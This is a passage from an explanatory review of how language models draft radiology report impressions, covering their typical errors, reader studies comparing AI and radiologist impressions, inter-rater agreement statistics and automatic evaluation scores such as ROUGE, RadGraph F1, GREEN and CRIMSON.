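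The second patient had a slightly enlarged nodule in the neck after cancer treatment. The original impression called it a possible metastasis and recommended a biopsy. The PEGASUS draft called inflammation more likely and recommended only "attention on follow-up". The physician objected that this was too definite, because the nodule could still be cancer. If a radiologist had signed the draft unchanged, the patient might have missed a biopsy. But the physician gave it 3 out of 5 for utility, which was high enough to be classed as clinically acceptable in the study.

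PEGASUS's impressions also sometimes contained contradictions. In a breast cancer case, the impression described cancer in the lymph nodes of the left armpit, then stated that there was no distant metastatic disease in the chest, abdomen or pelvis. The physician marked the second statement as wrong because the first described metastatic disease. That may be too strict, since doctors staging breast cancer normally count armpit nodes on the tumor's side as regional, not distant. But a reader in a hurry could take the second statement to mean that the cancer had not spread at all.

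There is less evidence on how often models overstate certainty. Khatami and colleagues report that GPT-4o used stronger certainty terms than trainees, with a mean of 4.23 out of 5 against 3.69. However, the trainees' mean was lower because they wrote more impressions with no certainty term, which scored 0. Among the impressions that included a term, the means work out at about 4.5 for GPT-4o and 4.6 for the trainees, so GPT-4o expressed certainty more often but no more strongly.

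The raters' comments in that study don't settle the matter either. They criticised seven of GPT-4o's impressions and four of the trainees' under the heading "Uncertainty/lack of qualifiers", which covers both sounding too doubtful and sounding too sure. None of the studies described here counts overcalls and undercalls separately for an LLM's drafts.

### Ranking and advice

These studies also don't count how often a draft lists the most serious finding too far down. The Mayo Clinic review of the GPT-4o drafts that least resembled the originals comes closest, but it groups wrong priorities with redundant detail.

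Missing advice is easier to count. In the Ottawa study by Khatami and colleagues, GPT-4o left out an expected next step less often than the trainees did. Raters could also mark advice as inappropriate, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. It also doesn't report which type of error made them think a few impressions could negatively affect the patient.

In the PET study, some of PEGASUS's recommendations were too vague to guide treatment. For example, a referring doctor can't tell from "attention on follow-up" when to repeat the scan or what change would justify a biopsy.

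### Information the model never received

The simplest cause is a mistake in the findings section, which a model without the images will repeat unless another part of the report reveals it. How often this happens is unknown, because most raters also saw only the text.

Missing history is another likely cause. Trienes and colleagues tested this by giving their models both the findings and each report's background section, which describes the patient and the examination. Almost all the automatic scores improved, which is fairly good evidence that context helps a model choose the same content as the radiologist. But the scores measure similarity to the original, so the models may not have made fewer dangerous errors.

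GPT-4o, working without the patients' records, matched the Ottawa trainees for correctness. The raters had not seen the records either, so this result doesn't show that patient history is unimportant.

The lack of earlier scans explains why a model cannot make its own comparisons, but not why it would invent one instead of leaving it out. The reason may partly be that the model treats a finding as stable unless the text mentions a change. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify abnormalities in X-ray reports as improving, stable or worsening. When one report described increased shadowing consistent with fluid in the lungs, GPT-4 answered "stable" and explained that the text gave no information about change. The test offered no "unknown" option, which encouraged this kind of guess. GPT-4 made only six clear mistakes in 1,326 cases, so it usually recognised a change when the text described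 one.

### Inference beyond the text

The findings usually don't contain the diagnosis or the advice, so the model has to infer them. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler form of this skill by asking GPT-4 whether one sentence from a radiology report followed from another. GPT-4 scored 78.9 out of 100 on pairs that required radiology knowledge and 93.5 on pairs that didn't. Asking it to reason step by step raised the first score from 74.0 to 78.9 and barely affected the second. Many current models reason in steps by default, so they may do better.

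GPT-4 sometimes confused findings that it could distinguish in other prompts. In one case, it treated "lungs are hyperinflated but clear" as equivalent to a longer sentence describing well-expanded, clear lungs. Hyperinflated lungs hold too much air, often because of emphysema, while well-expanded lungs are normal. When the researchers shortened the sentences to the two key phrases, GPT-4 told them apart.

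A model can avoid wrong inferences by staying close to the text, but the draft then explains less. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the findings described "left basilar opacities", or shadows at the base of the left lung. The original radiologist interpreted these as atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, while GPT-4 repeated "opacities". The reviewing radiologist preferred GPT-4's version. That version was closer to the written findings, but the original radiologist had seen the X-ray and may have been right about the collapse.

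*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* describes the same trade-off in a patient's question that mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy". GPT-4 kept the phrase, but the human expert changed it to "diabetic neuropathy", which adds a cause the patient had not stated. Readers had mixed reactions to GPT-4's literal approach.

### Long reports and long drafts

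The PET researchers expected omissions because long reports give a model more chances to leave something out. The Peking University team's drafts scored worst on PET-CT, but this is weak evidence for that explanation because PET-CT reports differ from CT and ultrasound reports in much more than length.

In the San Francisco scores, accuracy did not decline steadily as impressions got longer. The model's drafts averaged 3.66 out of 4 when the radiologist's impression was short, 3.45 when it was medium and 3.58 when it was long. This is only an indirect test of whether longer findings lead to errors, because a long set of findings can have a short impression. A better experiment would add normal findings to the same report and check whether the model started to omit abnormal ones.

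The cause of overlong drafts is clearer. General-purpose models tend to list everything unless the prompt specifies a length. Researchers who compared GPT-4 with medical experts warn that a summary can even be longer than the original text.

The same researchers changed other settings one at a time, using GPT-3.5 on chest X-ray reports. Raising the setting for randomness in word choice from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the overlap in medical concepts with the radiologists' impressions from 28.2 to 25.3 out of 100. The role given in the prompt had a larger effect. The score was 35.5 when the prompt called the model an expert medical professional, 30.7 when it gave no role, and 28.5 when it called the model a mystical wizard in Middle Earth. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models may be less sensitive to these settings.

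### Facts that appear only in the radiologist's impression

Fine-tuning can teach a model to state things that aren't in its input. The radiologists in *RadAdapt* noticed that some original impressions contained facts missing from the findings. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the radiologist's impression described congestion in the lungs' blood vessels as improved, although the findings didn't mention congestion. A model trained on many such pairs learns that "improved" and "unchanged" are likely words in an impression, even when nothing in the input supports them. The invented call to the referring doctor at 4:45 p.m. probably has the same cause, because real impressions often record such calls.

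The training reports can also be inconsistent. Of the 122,500 reports that Trienes and colleagues used for training, 11.9% had a findings section that also appeared in another report, and some of these matching reports had different impressions. The radiologists may have had good reasons for the differences, such as a different clinical question or something visible on the X-ray. But a model that receives only the findings cannot learn which impression fits which patient.

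This explanation is plausible and fits the examples well, but these studies did not test it directly. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the original reports and another on the same reports with every unsupported statement removed, then comparing the errors.

### An experiment with examples and a reviewer

Zeng and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause by building their system in stages. First, Llama 3.1-70B drafted impressions from only the name of the examination and the findings. Next, software added to the prompt the ten most similar reports from a set of 1,800, with their impressions. Finally, a second copy of Llama, the reviewer, compared each draft with the findings and requested corrections in up to three rounds. The reviewer did not receive the example reports. Before the experiment, the researchers removed notes about phone calls and patient management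 from the original impressions.

They then checked all 100 drafts from each stage for inconsistencies with the findings:

| System | Drafts with an inconsistency | Unsupported finding | Wrong change over time | Wrong size or severity | Wrong location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With ten similar reports | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| With similar reports and a reviewer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

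(A draft can contain more than one inconsistency. The paper's text and table disagree about whether one of them concerned size or severity.)

The examples made the drafts more like radiologists' impressions but less reliable. The increase from 2 to 10 is unlikely to be due to chance. A paired test gives a P value between 0.008 and 0.04, depending on how many reports had problems at both stages.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may have confused the model. The model may instead have copied phrases from the examples, which would explain why so many of the errors involved an unsupported "unchanged". Adding ten irrelevant documents of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. If the errors disappeared, copying would be the more likely cause.

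Giving the model similar reports as examples sometimes helped with the diagnosis. One X-ray showed overinflated lungs and thickening around the airways. Without examples, Llama suggested chronic bronchitis or bronchiolitis and recommended a possible CT. With them, it reproduced word for word the radiologist's impression of small airways disease, including bronchiolitis and reactive airways disease. Bronchiolitis mainly affects infants, so the patient may well have been a small child, for whom chronic bronchitis would be an odd suggestion and a CT would usually be unnecessary. The input didn't include the patient's age, but the examples may have made up for that.

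The reviewer removed all seven unsupported findings but none of the six errors about change over time. Its reasoning was that an abnormality must be unchanged if the findings didn't mention a change, and GPT-4's drafts rested on the same assumption. This is not surprising, because the same model did the drafting and the reviewing. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the reviewer needs training on change over time. A simpler first step would be an explicit instruction to delete any comparison that isn't in the findings.

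The reviewer's prompt covered only consistency, so the reviewer could also approve a draft with a serious omission. In the paper's main worked example, the findings placed the tip of a breathing tube near the entrance to the right main airway. A tube that goes in too far can send air to only one lung, and a doctor may need to pull it back at once. An example report in the prompt described a similar problem, and its impression began with the tube's position. Llama's draft began "Tubes as described above". The reviewer made Llama correct a statement about fluid in the lungs, then approved the draft with that first line unchanged.

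## Do radiologists and referring doctors prefer the same impressions?

Radiologists and referring doctors do not always prefer the same impressions. In a blinded study of CT reports on cancer patients, published in 2026, radiologists seldom preferred GPT-4.1's drafts, while cancer doctors chose them about as often as the human impressions. The radiologists rated the drafts about as correct as the human impressions and objected mainly to their length. Clinicians who rated the same impressions agreed little about correctness, so their ratings are weak evidence of how many drafts contained errors.

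### Three versions of 200 impressions

Phadke and colleagues randomly selected 200 reports, 50 by each of four abdominal radiologists at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. The scans dated from February 2023 to August 2024, before the hospital used AI to draft impressions. Each case had three versions of the impression: the radiologist's original, a draft by Rad AI's fine-tuned model and a draft by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's prompt listed more than a dozen good practices for writing impressions.

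Ten clinicians compared the versions without being told who or what had written them. The four original radiologists, who had 14 to 24 years' experience, each judged their own 50 cases. Three independent abdominal radiologists and three oncologists (cancer doctors) each judged 80 cases. In each of these two groups, 40 cases went to two raters so the researchers could measure agreement.

The radiologists rated completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 3. The oncologists rated clarity and clinical utility instead. Everyone rated possible harm and chose a favourite version of each impression.

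Rad AI had a commercial interest in the outcome, and seven of the fourteen authors, including the first and corresponding authors, list the company as an affiliation. The comparison was also uneven, because only Rad AI's model had learned from the radiologists' own reports. This matters most for the preferences. The correctness ratings are less suspect because they show no advantage for the company's model over GPT-4.1.

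### What each group chose

The paper gives the differences between the groups' preferences, from which the percentages below follow.

| Raters | Original | Rad AI | GPT-4.1 | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% | 200 |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% | 240 |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% | 240 |

In 200 cases, the original radiologists chose their own impression 105 times, Rad AI's draft 87 times and GPT-4.1's draft 8 times. The difference between 105 and 87 could easily be due to chance. Phadke and colleagues report a P value of 0.07 for it, but they used a test meant for separate samples, and these choices came from the same 200 cases. Comparing the two counts directly gives a P value of about 0.19. The independent radiologists, who had not written any of the original impressions, chose the originals about as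 often as Rad AI's drafts.

The oncologists' choices were split almost evenly three ways. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the oncologists may still have had a preference. With 240 choices, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 percentage points in favour of the originals to about 13 in favour of GPT-4.1. The range should be wider still, because it treats the choices as independent when only three doctors made them. Even so, the independent radiologists preferred the originals to GPT-4.1 by 29 points, which is well outside the calculated range.

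The ratings help explain the choices:

| Rating (1 to 3) | Raters | Original | Rad AI | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Original radiologists | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
| Completeness | Independent radiologists | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| Correctness | Original radiologists | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Correctness | Independent radiologists | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Conciseness | Original radiologists | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |
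| Conciseness | Independent radiologists | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| Clarity | Oncologists | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 |
| Clinical utility | Oncologists | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.69 |
| Extent of harm (lower is better) | Original radiologists | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Extent of harm (lower is better) | Independent radiologists | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Extent of harm (lower is better) | Oncologists | 1.17 | 1.18 | 1.05 |

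Both groups of radiologists found GPT-4.1's drafts the most complete and by far the least concise. The drafts averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the original impressions. The independent radiologists also rated GPT-4.1's drafts slightly more correct than their colleagues' impressions (P = 0.04). This is weak evidence of a real difference, because the paper makes 42 such comparisons and about two would reach that level by chance.

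Prejudice against AI probably does not explain the radiologists' choices, even if they could recognize GPT-4.1's drafts by their length. A general prejudice should also have lowered the drafts' marks for correctness and completeness, which did not happen.

The published means and standard deviations also allow an estimate of how often the independent radiologists gave the lowest mark for correctness, which meant substantial errors or fabrications. If every mark was a whole number, only a few combinations of marks fit those figures. In these combinations, the originals got the lowest mark four times, Rad AI's drafts four or five times and GPT-4.1's six or seven times, out of 240 ratings each. GPT-4.1 had the highest average and probably also the most bottom marks, but the counts are too small to rank the three.

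The paper's text also says that neither group of radiologists saw a significant difference in harm between human and AI impressions. But in its table, the independent radiologists' ratings for the extent of possible harm differ significantly, at 1.21 for Rad AI's drafts and 1.12 for the originals (P = 0.03). This could be another chance result.

### What each reader needs

Radiologists and oncologists use impressions for different purposes. A radiologist who writes impressions all day knows which findings rarely matter and tends to see those findings as clutter. An oncologist has to decide whether to continue, change or stop a treatment, and may want to know that a finding has not changed. For the patient who had had liver surgery for bile duct cancer, GPT-4.1 mentioned stable lung nodules that the radiologist had left out. That line might reassure an oncologist that the cancer had not spread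 to the lungs.

Referring doctors also differ among themselves. In the French survey by Kassab and colleagues, 88.9% of emergency doctors copied the radiologist's conclusion unchanged into their records, while 58.0% of oncologists reworded it. Unwanted items stay in the record when a doctor copies the impression whole, but a doctor who is already rewording it can easily leave them out.

Of the 189 surgeons who responded, 64 said they looked only at the images. Only 43.9% of surgeons thought a radiologist's advice on managing the patient added value, compared with 67.4% of doctors in medical specialties. An impression with detailed advice might therefore please a general practitioner and irritate a surgeon, so the three oncologists in Florida cannot represent all these readers.

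### Who can notice an error

Whether a reader notices an error depends on what else they know. Suppose a draft for the invented patient puts the growing nodule in the left lung instead of the right. A radiologist with the findings at hand can see the mistake. The emergency doctor has never met the patient and has little chance of spotting it from the impression alone. A surgeon who looks at the scan would probably catch it.

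An oncologist may notice errors that a radiologist would miss. For example, if a draft describes a liver lesion as new, an oncologist who has been treating it for a year will know that's wrong, while a radiologist who has only the current findings has no reason to object.

Health Imaging's *GPT-4 can proofread radiology reports for a penny apiece* describes a study in which GPT-4 detected more factual errors in reports than human readers did. The researchers explain that even experienced doctors can overlook such errors because they often come from a change of a few characters and leave the sentence reading smoothly. For example, most sentences that contain "right" read just as well with "left" in its place.

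In the French survey, about 7% of doctors said they had made a medical error because they had not read a report carefully enough, and 38.8% were unsure whether they had.

### Missed mistakes or useful detail?

The oncologists viewed GPT-4.1 more favourably, perhaps because they missed mistakes that radiologists noticed or because they valued the extra explanation.

Missed mistakes don't seem to be the main reason, because radiologists rated GPT-4.1's drafts as highly for correctness as the other versions. The oncologists saw less potential for harm in GPT-4.1's drafts than in the originals (1.05 against 1.17 for extent), which could mean that they overlooked errors. It could also mean that they worried more about omissions, since the radiologists agreed that GPT-4.1 left out the least. The oncologists did not rate correctness, so the study has no direct measure of how many errors they noticed.

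The evidence that oncologists valued explanation is mixed. They found GPT-4.1's drafts clearer than the originals (2.92 against 2.79, P < 0.001), and Phadke and colleagues suggest that extra context helps readers who are not radiologists. But the oncologists rated the drafts no more useful and did not choose them significantly more often. Many of the French doctors who left comments wanted shorter, clearer conclusions, though those in oncology also asked for the stage of the cancer and a standard score for its response to treatment.

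The oncologists seem to have minded the length less than the radiologists did, rather than preferring longer impressions in general. This is a guess, because the oncologists did not rate conciseness.

Sun and colleagues found a similar split with GPT-4. Missed mistakes more plausibly explain this one, because the radiologists did complain of unsupported statements, and GPT-4's one-line impressions were too short for extra explanation.

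An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would write a short and a long version of each impression, plant the same error in half the copies of each, and ask radiologists and referring doctors to rate them. Doctors who miss mistakes would rate the false versions as highly as the true ones, while those who value explanation would prefer the long version even when both were correct.

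### How to measure agreement

All these comparisons rest on averages, which are more informative if two clinicians who read the same impression tend to give it the same score. The simplest measure of this is the percentage of impressions on which they agree, but if nearly every impression gets a 3, two raters will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore compare the raters' disagreement with the amount expected by chance.

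Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines a measure of this kind:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how much the raters would disagree if all their marks were shuffled and reassigned at random. Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. On an ordered scale, the formula can give more weight to larger disagreements, so that a 1 against a 3 counts more than a 2 against a 3.

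Suppose two raters score the same 40 drafts for correctness. Each gives 38 threes and 2 twos, but they give their twos to different drafts. They disagree on 4 drafts and agree on the other 36, or 90% of them.

The observed disagreement is 4/40, or 0.100. To find the expected disagreement, put all 80 marks, 76 threes and 4 twos, into a bag and draw two. The probability that they differ is 2 × (76/80) × (4/79), or about 0.096. So:

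α = 1 − (0.100 / 0.096) ≈ −0.04

The raters agreed on 90% of the drafts, but only on those that neither had doubts about. Each rater found two drafts faulty that the other did not, so their agreement, measured by alpha, was slightly worse than chance.

Alpha is also very sensitive in a case like this, where changing a couple of the 80 marks can turn very poor agreement into perfect agreement. If the raters had each given one of their twos to the same draft, they would have agreed on 95% of the drafts, and alpha would have been 0.48. If they had given both twos to the same drafts, alpha would have been 1.

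Statisticians know this problem well. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) describes it as a paradox that affects kappa, a related family of measures, whenever the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both high. In *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk* (2026), almost all the ratings were the same, so the researchers reported the plain percentage of agreement as their main measure.

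However, a near-zero alpha can also reflect a problem with the rating scale. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* (2026), raters scored the language and clarity of hospital discharge summaries. Alpha was 0.02, but another measure, less affected by lopsided marks, was 0.88. The researchers think the lack of variation in scores explains part of the gap, but that the scale may also have been poor at distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

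### The published figures

The table shows how far raters agreed in three of the reader studies. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the researchers published them.

| Study and raters | What they judged | Measure | Agreement | Cases in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phadke and colleagues, independent radiologists | Correctness | Alpha | 0.03 (−0.10 to 0.16) | 40 |
| | Completeness | Alpha | 0.30 (0.09 to 0.50) | 40 |
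| | Conciseness | Alpha | 0.67 (0.54 to 0.76) | 40 |
| | Preferred version | Alpha | 0.03 (−0.17 to 0.23) | 40 |
| Phadke and colleagues, oncologists | Clarity | Alpha | 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.23) | 40 |
| | Clinical utility | Alpha | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.01) | 40 |
| | Preferred version | Alpha | 0.29 (0.05 to 0.50) | 40 |
| Serapio and colleagues, chest radiologists | Clinical accuracy | Intraclass correlation | 0.67 | 60 |
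| | Stylistic quality | Intraclass correlation | 0.57 | 60 |
| Khatami and colleagues, nuclear medicine physicians | Not specified | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 | 12 |

Phadke and colleagues treat agreement as strong above 0.8, moderate from 0.67 to 0.8 and poor below 0.67. Only agreement on conciseness reached the moderate level in their study. Agreement on harm was also poor, between 0.05 and 0.12 in both groups.

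The low alpha for correctness, 0.03, resembles the worked case. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, about 86% of the independent radiologists' correctness marks were threes. With so many threes, two radiologists could give the same mark about three times in four and still have an alpha of 0.03. Most of that agreement would be on impressions that neither faulted. When one radiologist found an error, the other was hardly more likely than usual to find one in the same impression.

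The radiologists plainly agreed that GPT-4.1's drafts were wordy, and that alone could account for nearly all of the 0.67 for conciseness. The researchers appear to have calculated this alpha across all three versions together, and GPT-4.1's drafts were far longer than the rest. If two radiologists agreed only that GPT-4.1's drafts were generally too long, and otherwise gave their usual range of marks at random, alpha would still be about 0.65, because nearly two-thirds of the variation in the marks is between GPT-4.1 and the other two versions. We don't know whether the radiologists agreed about which of the short impressions were too long.

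The three versions had similar average lengths, so length doesn't explain the 0.30 for completeness. Radiologists seem to agree somewhat more about what is missing from an impression than about what is wrong in it.

The independent radiologists clearly disliked GPT-4.1's drafts, but they rarely agreed on which version was best. Two radiologists chose the same version in roughly 40% of cases, against 38% expected by chance (alpha = 0.03). Agreement was this low because, once they had ruled out GPT-4.1's draft, their choice between the original and Rad AI's draft was close to random.

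The oncologists chose the same version in about half of the shared cases, compared with a third expected by chance. Their choices were probably split evenly overall because different versions suited different cases. Each oncologist made a third of the group's choices, so GPT-4.1 could also have reached its 33.8% if one doctor always chose it and the other two almost never did. But then the oncologists should have disagreed often, and alpha would probably have been lower.

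### Why the other studies look better

An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in the marks that comes from real differences between the impressions rather than between raters. Serapio and colleagues report 0.67 for clinical accuracy, far higher than 0.03, partly because their marks varied more. The variance was 0.58 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.17 for the independent radiologists' correctness marks on a three-point scale. With more bad impressions to find, raters have more chance to agree on which ones are bad. Serapio and colleagues left out the correlation for grammar because those marks barely varied.

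There is a second reason for caution. An intraclass correlation can describe either a single rater's marks or the average of several raters' marks, and the paper doesn't specify which. Averaging raises the figure, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The reliability of 0.67 could be for a single radiologist's ratings, which would mean that individual radiologists agreed fairly well. It could also be for the average of all five radiologists' ratings. In that case, the reliability for each radiologist alone would be only about 0.29, which would mean that they agreed rather poorly.

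When agreement is close to zero, a single radiologist's correctness mark is very unreliable. By the same formula, at a reliability of 0.03, about 66 radiologists would have to mark each impression for their average mark to reach a reliability of 0.67. At 0.16, the top of the confidence interval, it would take 11.

Khatami and colleagues report the highest figure, a kappa of 0.71, but don't specify which of their questions it covers. With only 12 cases, it is also very imprecise. If it covers correctness, for example, and three raters all judge 11 impressions correct and one incorrect, kappa is 1. If one rater instead judges that last impression correct, kappa falls to 0.47.

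The Peking University team showed how the three clinicians' averages differed but gave no single measure of agreement. For replaceability, the strictest clinician's averages never exceeded 2.97 out of 5. The second clinician's best averages were 3.99 for CT, 3.82 for ultrasound and 3.02 for PET-CT. The most lenient clinician's were 4.08, 4.56 and 3.98. For PET-CT, two clinicians therefore rated even the best drafts about neutral or lower, while the most lenient rated them nearly good enough to use.

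Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an oncologist, a radiologist and a lung specialist may want different things from an impression. But their study had two surgeons and one radiologist, too few to separate differences between specialties from differences in how strict each person was.

Despite these differences, all three clinicians' scores changed in similar ways when the team added examples to the prompt. Because the clinicians disagreed about how good the drafts were, the comparison between prompts is more trustworthy than any claim that the drafts met a particular standard.

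### What the ratings can support

Low agreement weakens some results more than others. The finding that radiologists consider GPT-4.1's drafts too long is reliable, because the difference is huge and two separate groups of radiologists found it. The finding that they prefer the shorter versions is nearly as reliable, at least at this hospital and with this prompt.

The equal scores for correctness are much weaker evidence. All three versions may have contained equally few errors, or the raters may not have recognised the errors. Marks this inconsistent can easily hide a real difference between two versions. The study therefore gives no sign that GPT-4.1 made more errors of meaning than radiologists, but it does not establish that the two were equally accurate.

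Phadke and colleagues argue that the low agreement probably reflects legitimate differences in clinical judgment and communication preferences rather than measurement error. This explanation is reasonable for clinical utility, because two oncologists can want different details about the same patient. It is less convincing for correctness, because radiologists may reasonably disagree about whether "probably benign" is too strong but not about which lung contains a nodule.

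When only one rater marks down an impression, the other may have missed the error or may have a different standard for what is acceptable. Researchers could find out which by showing the second rater the alleged error alongside the findings and, ideally, the scan. If the second rater still thought the statement was acceptable, the two would have different standards.

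## Can automatic scores or a second model find the errors?

Automatic scores and a second model can find only some of the errors. Automatic scores can roughly compare drafting models across many reports, but they correlate too weakly with radiologists' error counts to show that a single draft is accurate. A second language model can catch many contradictions between a draft and the findings, such as a wrong side, though it may raise several false alarms for each real error. Neither can detect what the radiologist overlooked on the scan if it has only the text.

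Most scores compare a draft with a reference impression. Researchers can use them on old reports, but a hospital can't use them on a new patient's report, which has no reference impression yet. A proofreading model needs only the report.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the draft gives the precision, *P*. Dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall, *R*. The usual score combines the two:

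F = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference impression is "No evidence of pulmonary embolism" and the draft is "Evidence of pulmonary embolism". All four words of the draft appear in the reference in the same order, so *P* is 4/4 and *R* is 4/5. The score is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89, even though the draft means the opposite of the reference.

| Draft | Correct? | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
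| Evidence of pulmonary embolism | No | 4 | 0.89 |
| No pulmonary embolism | Yes | 3 | 0.75 |
| Negative for PE | Yes | 0 | 0 |

BERTScore, a later alternative, compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling, so it can give credit for synonyms. But it still tends to score opposite statements about the same disease as similar.

### Matching findings

RadGraph F1 compares the clinical content of two texts. A program trained on annotated reports marks the anatomical terms and observations in each text, and whether each observation is present, absent or uncertain. It also marks relations, such as which lobe contains a nodule. According to *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025), the original score is the average of two F values, one for matching terms and one for matching relations. Later variants define a match more strictly.

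If the program labels everything correctly and the score uses the labels, "embolism" no longer matches in the first draft above, because it is labeled absent in the reference and present in the draft. But "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" still count as different terms, so the correct draft "Negative for PE" would again score 0. RaTEScore, a related measure, is designed to avoid this by matching synonyms.

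### Language models as judges

A newer approach is to have a language model read both texts and list the differences. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 do this for 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a smaller open model on its answers. The judge counts the findings that match and sorts the errors into six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that isn't in the reference, and an omitted comparison. It also decides whether each error is clinically significant. The score is:

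GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

This formula counts every significant error equally. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each abnormal finding by its importance: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's care but is not urgent, 0.25 if it needs no action, and 0 if it is expected or harmless. An omitted finding loses its whole weight. A finding of weight *w* with one significant mistake in its details, such as the wrong side, keeps *w* × *w*/(*w* + 0.5). False findings count against the total.

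The invented patient's four-item impression shows the difference. Suppose the growing nodule has a weight of 0.5, the effusion and the stable nodule have weights of 0.25 each, and GREEN's judge classifies every fault described below as significant.

| Fault in an otherwise perfect draft | GREEN | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the growing nodule | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Puts the growing nodule in the left lung | 0.75 | 0.75 |
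| Omits the small effusion | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Omits "No pulmonary embolism" | 0.75 | 1.00 |

CRIMSON correctly penalises the missing cancer more than the missing effusion, but it penalises the wrong lung no more than the effusion. It also ignores normal findings, because radiologists differ in how many they list. That is reasonable for the body of a chest X-ray report, which Baharoon and colleagues designed it to score. In this impression, however, the normal finding is the answer to the emergency doctor's question.

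Small language models used as judges can also miss a reversed meaning. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025) asked four open models to rate the similarity of two reports out of 10. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gave identical reports an average score of 9.7 and reports that differed by a negation an average of 8.7. The other three models lowered their scores by 0.4 at most. Each pair was supposed to differ by a single negation, such as "back muscle spasm" and "no back muscle spasm", but two of the three printed examples contain two reversals, which makes the small drops more worrying.

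### How closely the scores follow radiologists

Researchers usually test a score by checking whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists do. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the share of report pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the score ranks 80% of pairs in the same order as radiologists.

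An early GPT-4 judge did better than word matching on this measure. In *Leveraging Professional Radiologists' Expertise to Enhance LLMs' Evaluation for Radiology Reports*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the judge detailed instructions and five worked examples. It reached 0.48 on 95 pairs of chest X-ray reports, compared with 0.29 for METEOR, the best word-based score.

Later results vary widely between datasets. Ostmeier and colleagues used 200 pairs of chest X-ray reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had radiologists mark errors in 624 chest X-ray texts written by image-reading models: three versions of the findings for each of 148 studies and three versions of the impression for each of 60. In the table, tau is positive when better scores go with fewer errors.

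| Score | Ostmeier and colleagues, 200 pairs | Xu and colleagues, all 624 texts | Xu and colleagues, impressions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | Not in the top three |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | Not in the top three |

(Ostmeier and colleagues give 0.57 for RadGraph F1 in their table but 0.47 in their text.)

The last column is the most relevant to drafting, and its results are discouraging. It compares versions of the same patient's impression, so differences between patients don't affect it. At a tau of 0.22, ROUGE gives a better score to the version with fewer errors about 61% of the time. The confidence interval runs from about 52% to 69%, so the data cannot establish which score is best for impressions, but word matching wasn't clearly worse than GREEN there. Even this test did not use drafts written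 from a radiologist's findings.

Length explains some of the confusing results. A longer report offers more chances for error, so the number of statements in it partly predicts the number of errors. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, using Xu and colleagues' 624 texts. Counting the findings in the two reports, without checking any of them, gave a tau of 0.26 with total errors, compared with 0.18 for GREEN. Their method, which used a model called Jev to check each statement in one report against the other, reached 0.40. On a subset of 200 texts, a more elaborate judge called RadMatch reached 0.49 for significant errors, compared with 0.26 for Jev. These results combine findings and impressions.

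The comparison is a little unfair to GREEN, because GREEN is a ratio and the radiologists' measure was a count. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini apply GREEN's instructions, then scored its answers both as a ratio and as a plain count of the errors it listed. On 148 chest X-rays with error counts, the ratio reached 0.33 and the count 0.56. On 444 passages from nine types of imaging, which experts had rated from 0 to 5 for overall quality, the ratio reached 0.42 and the count 0.20.

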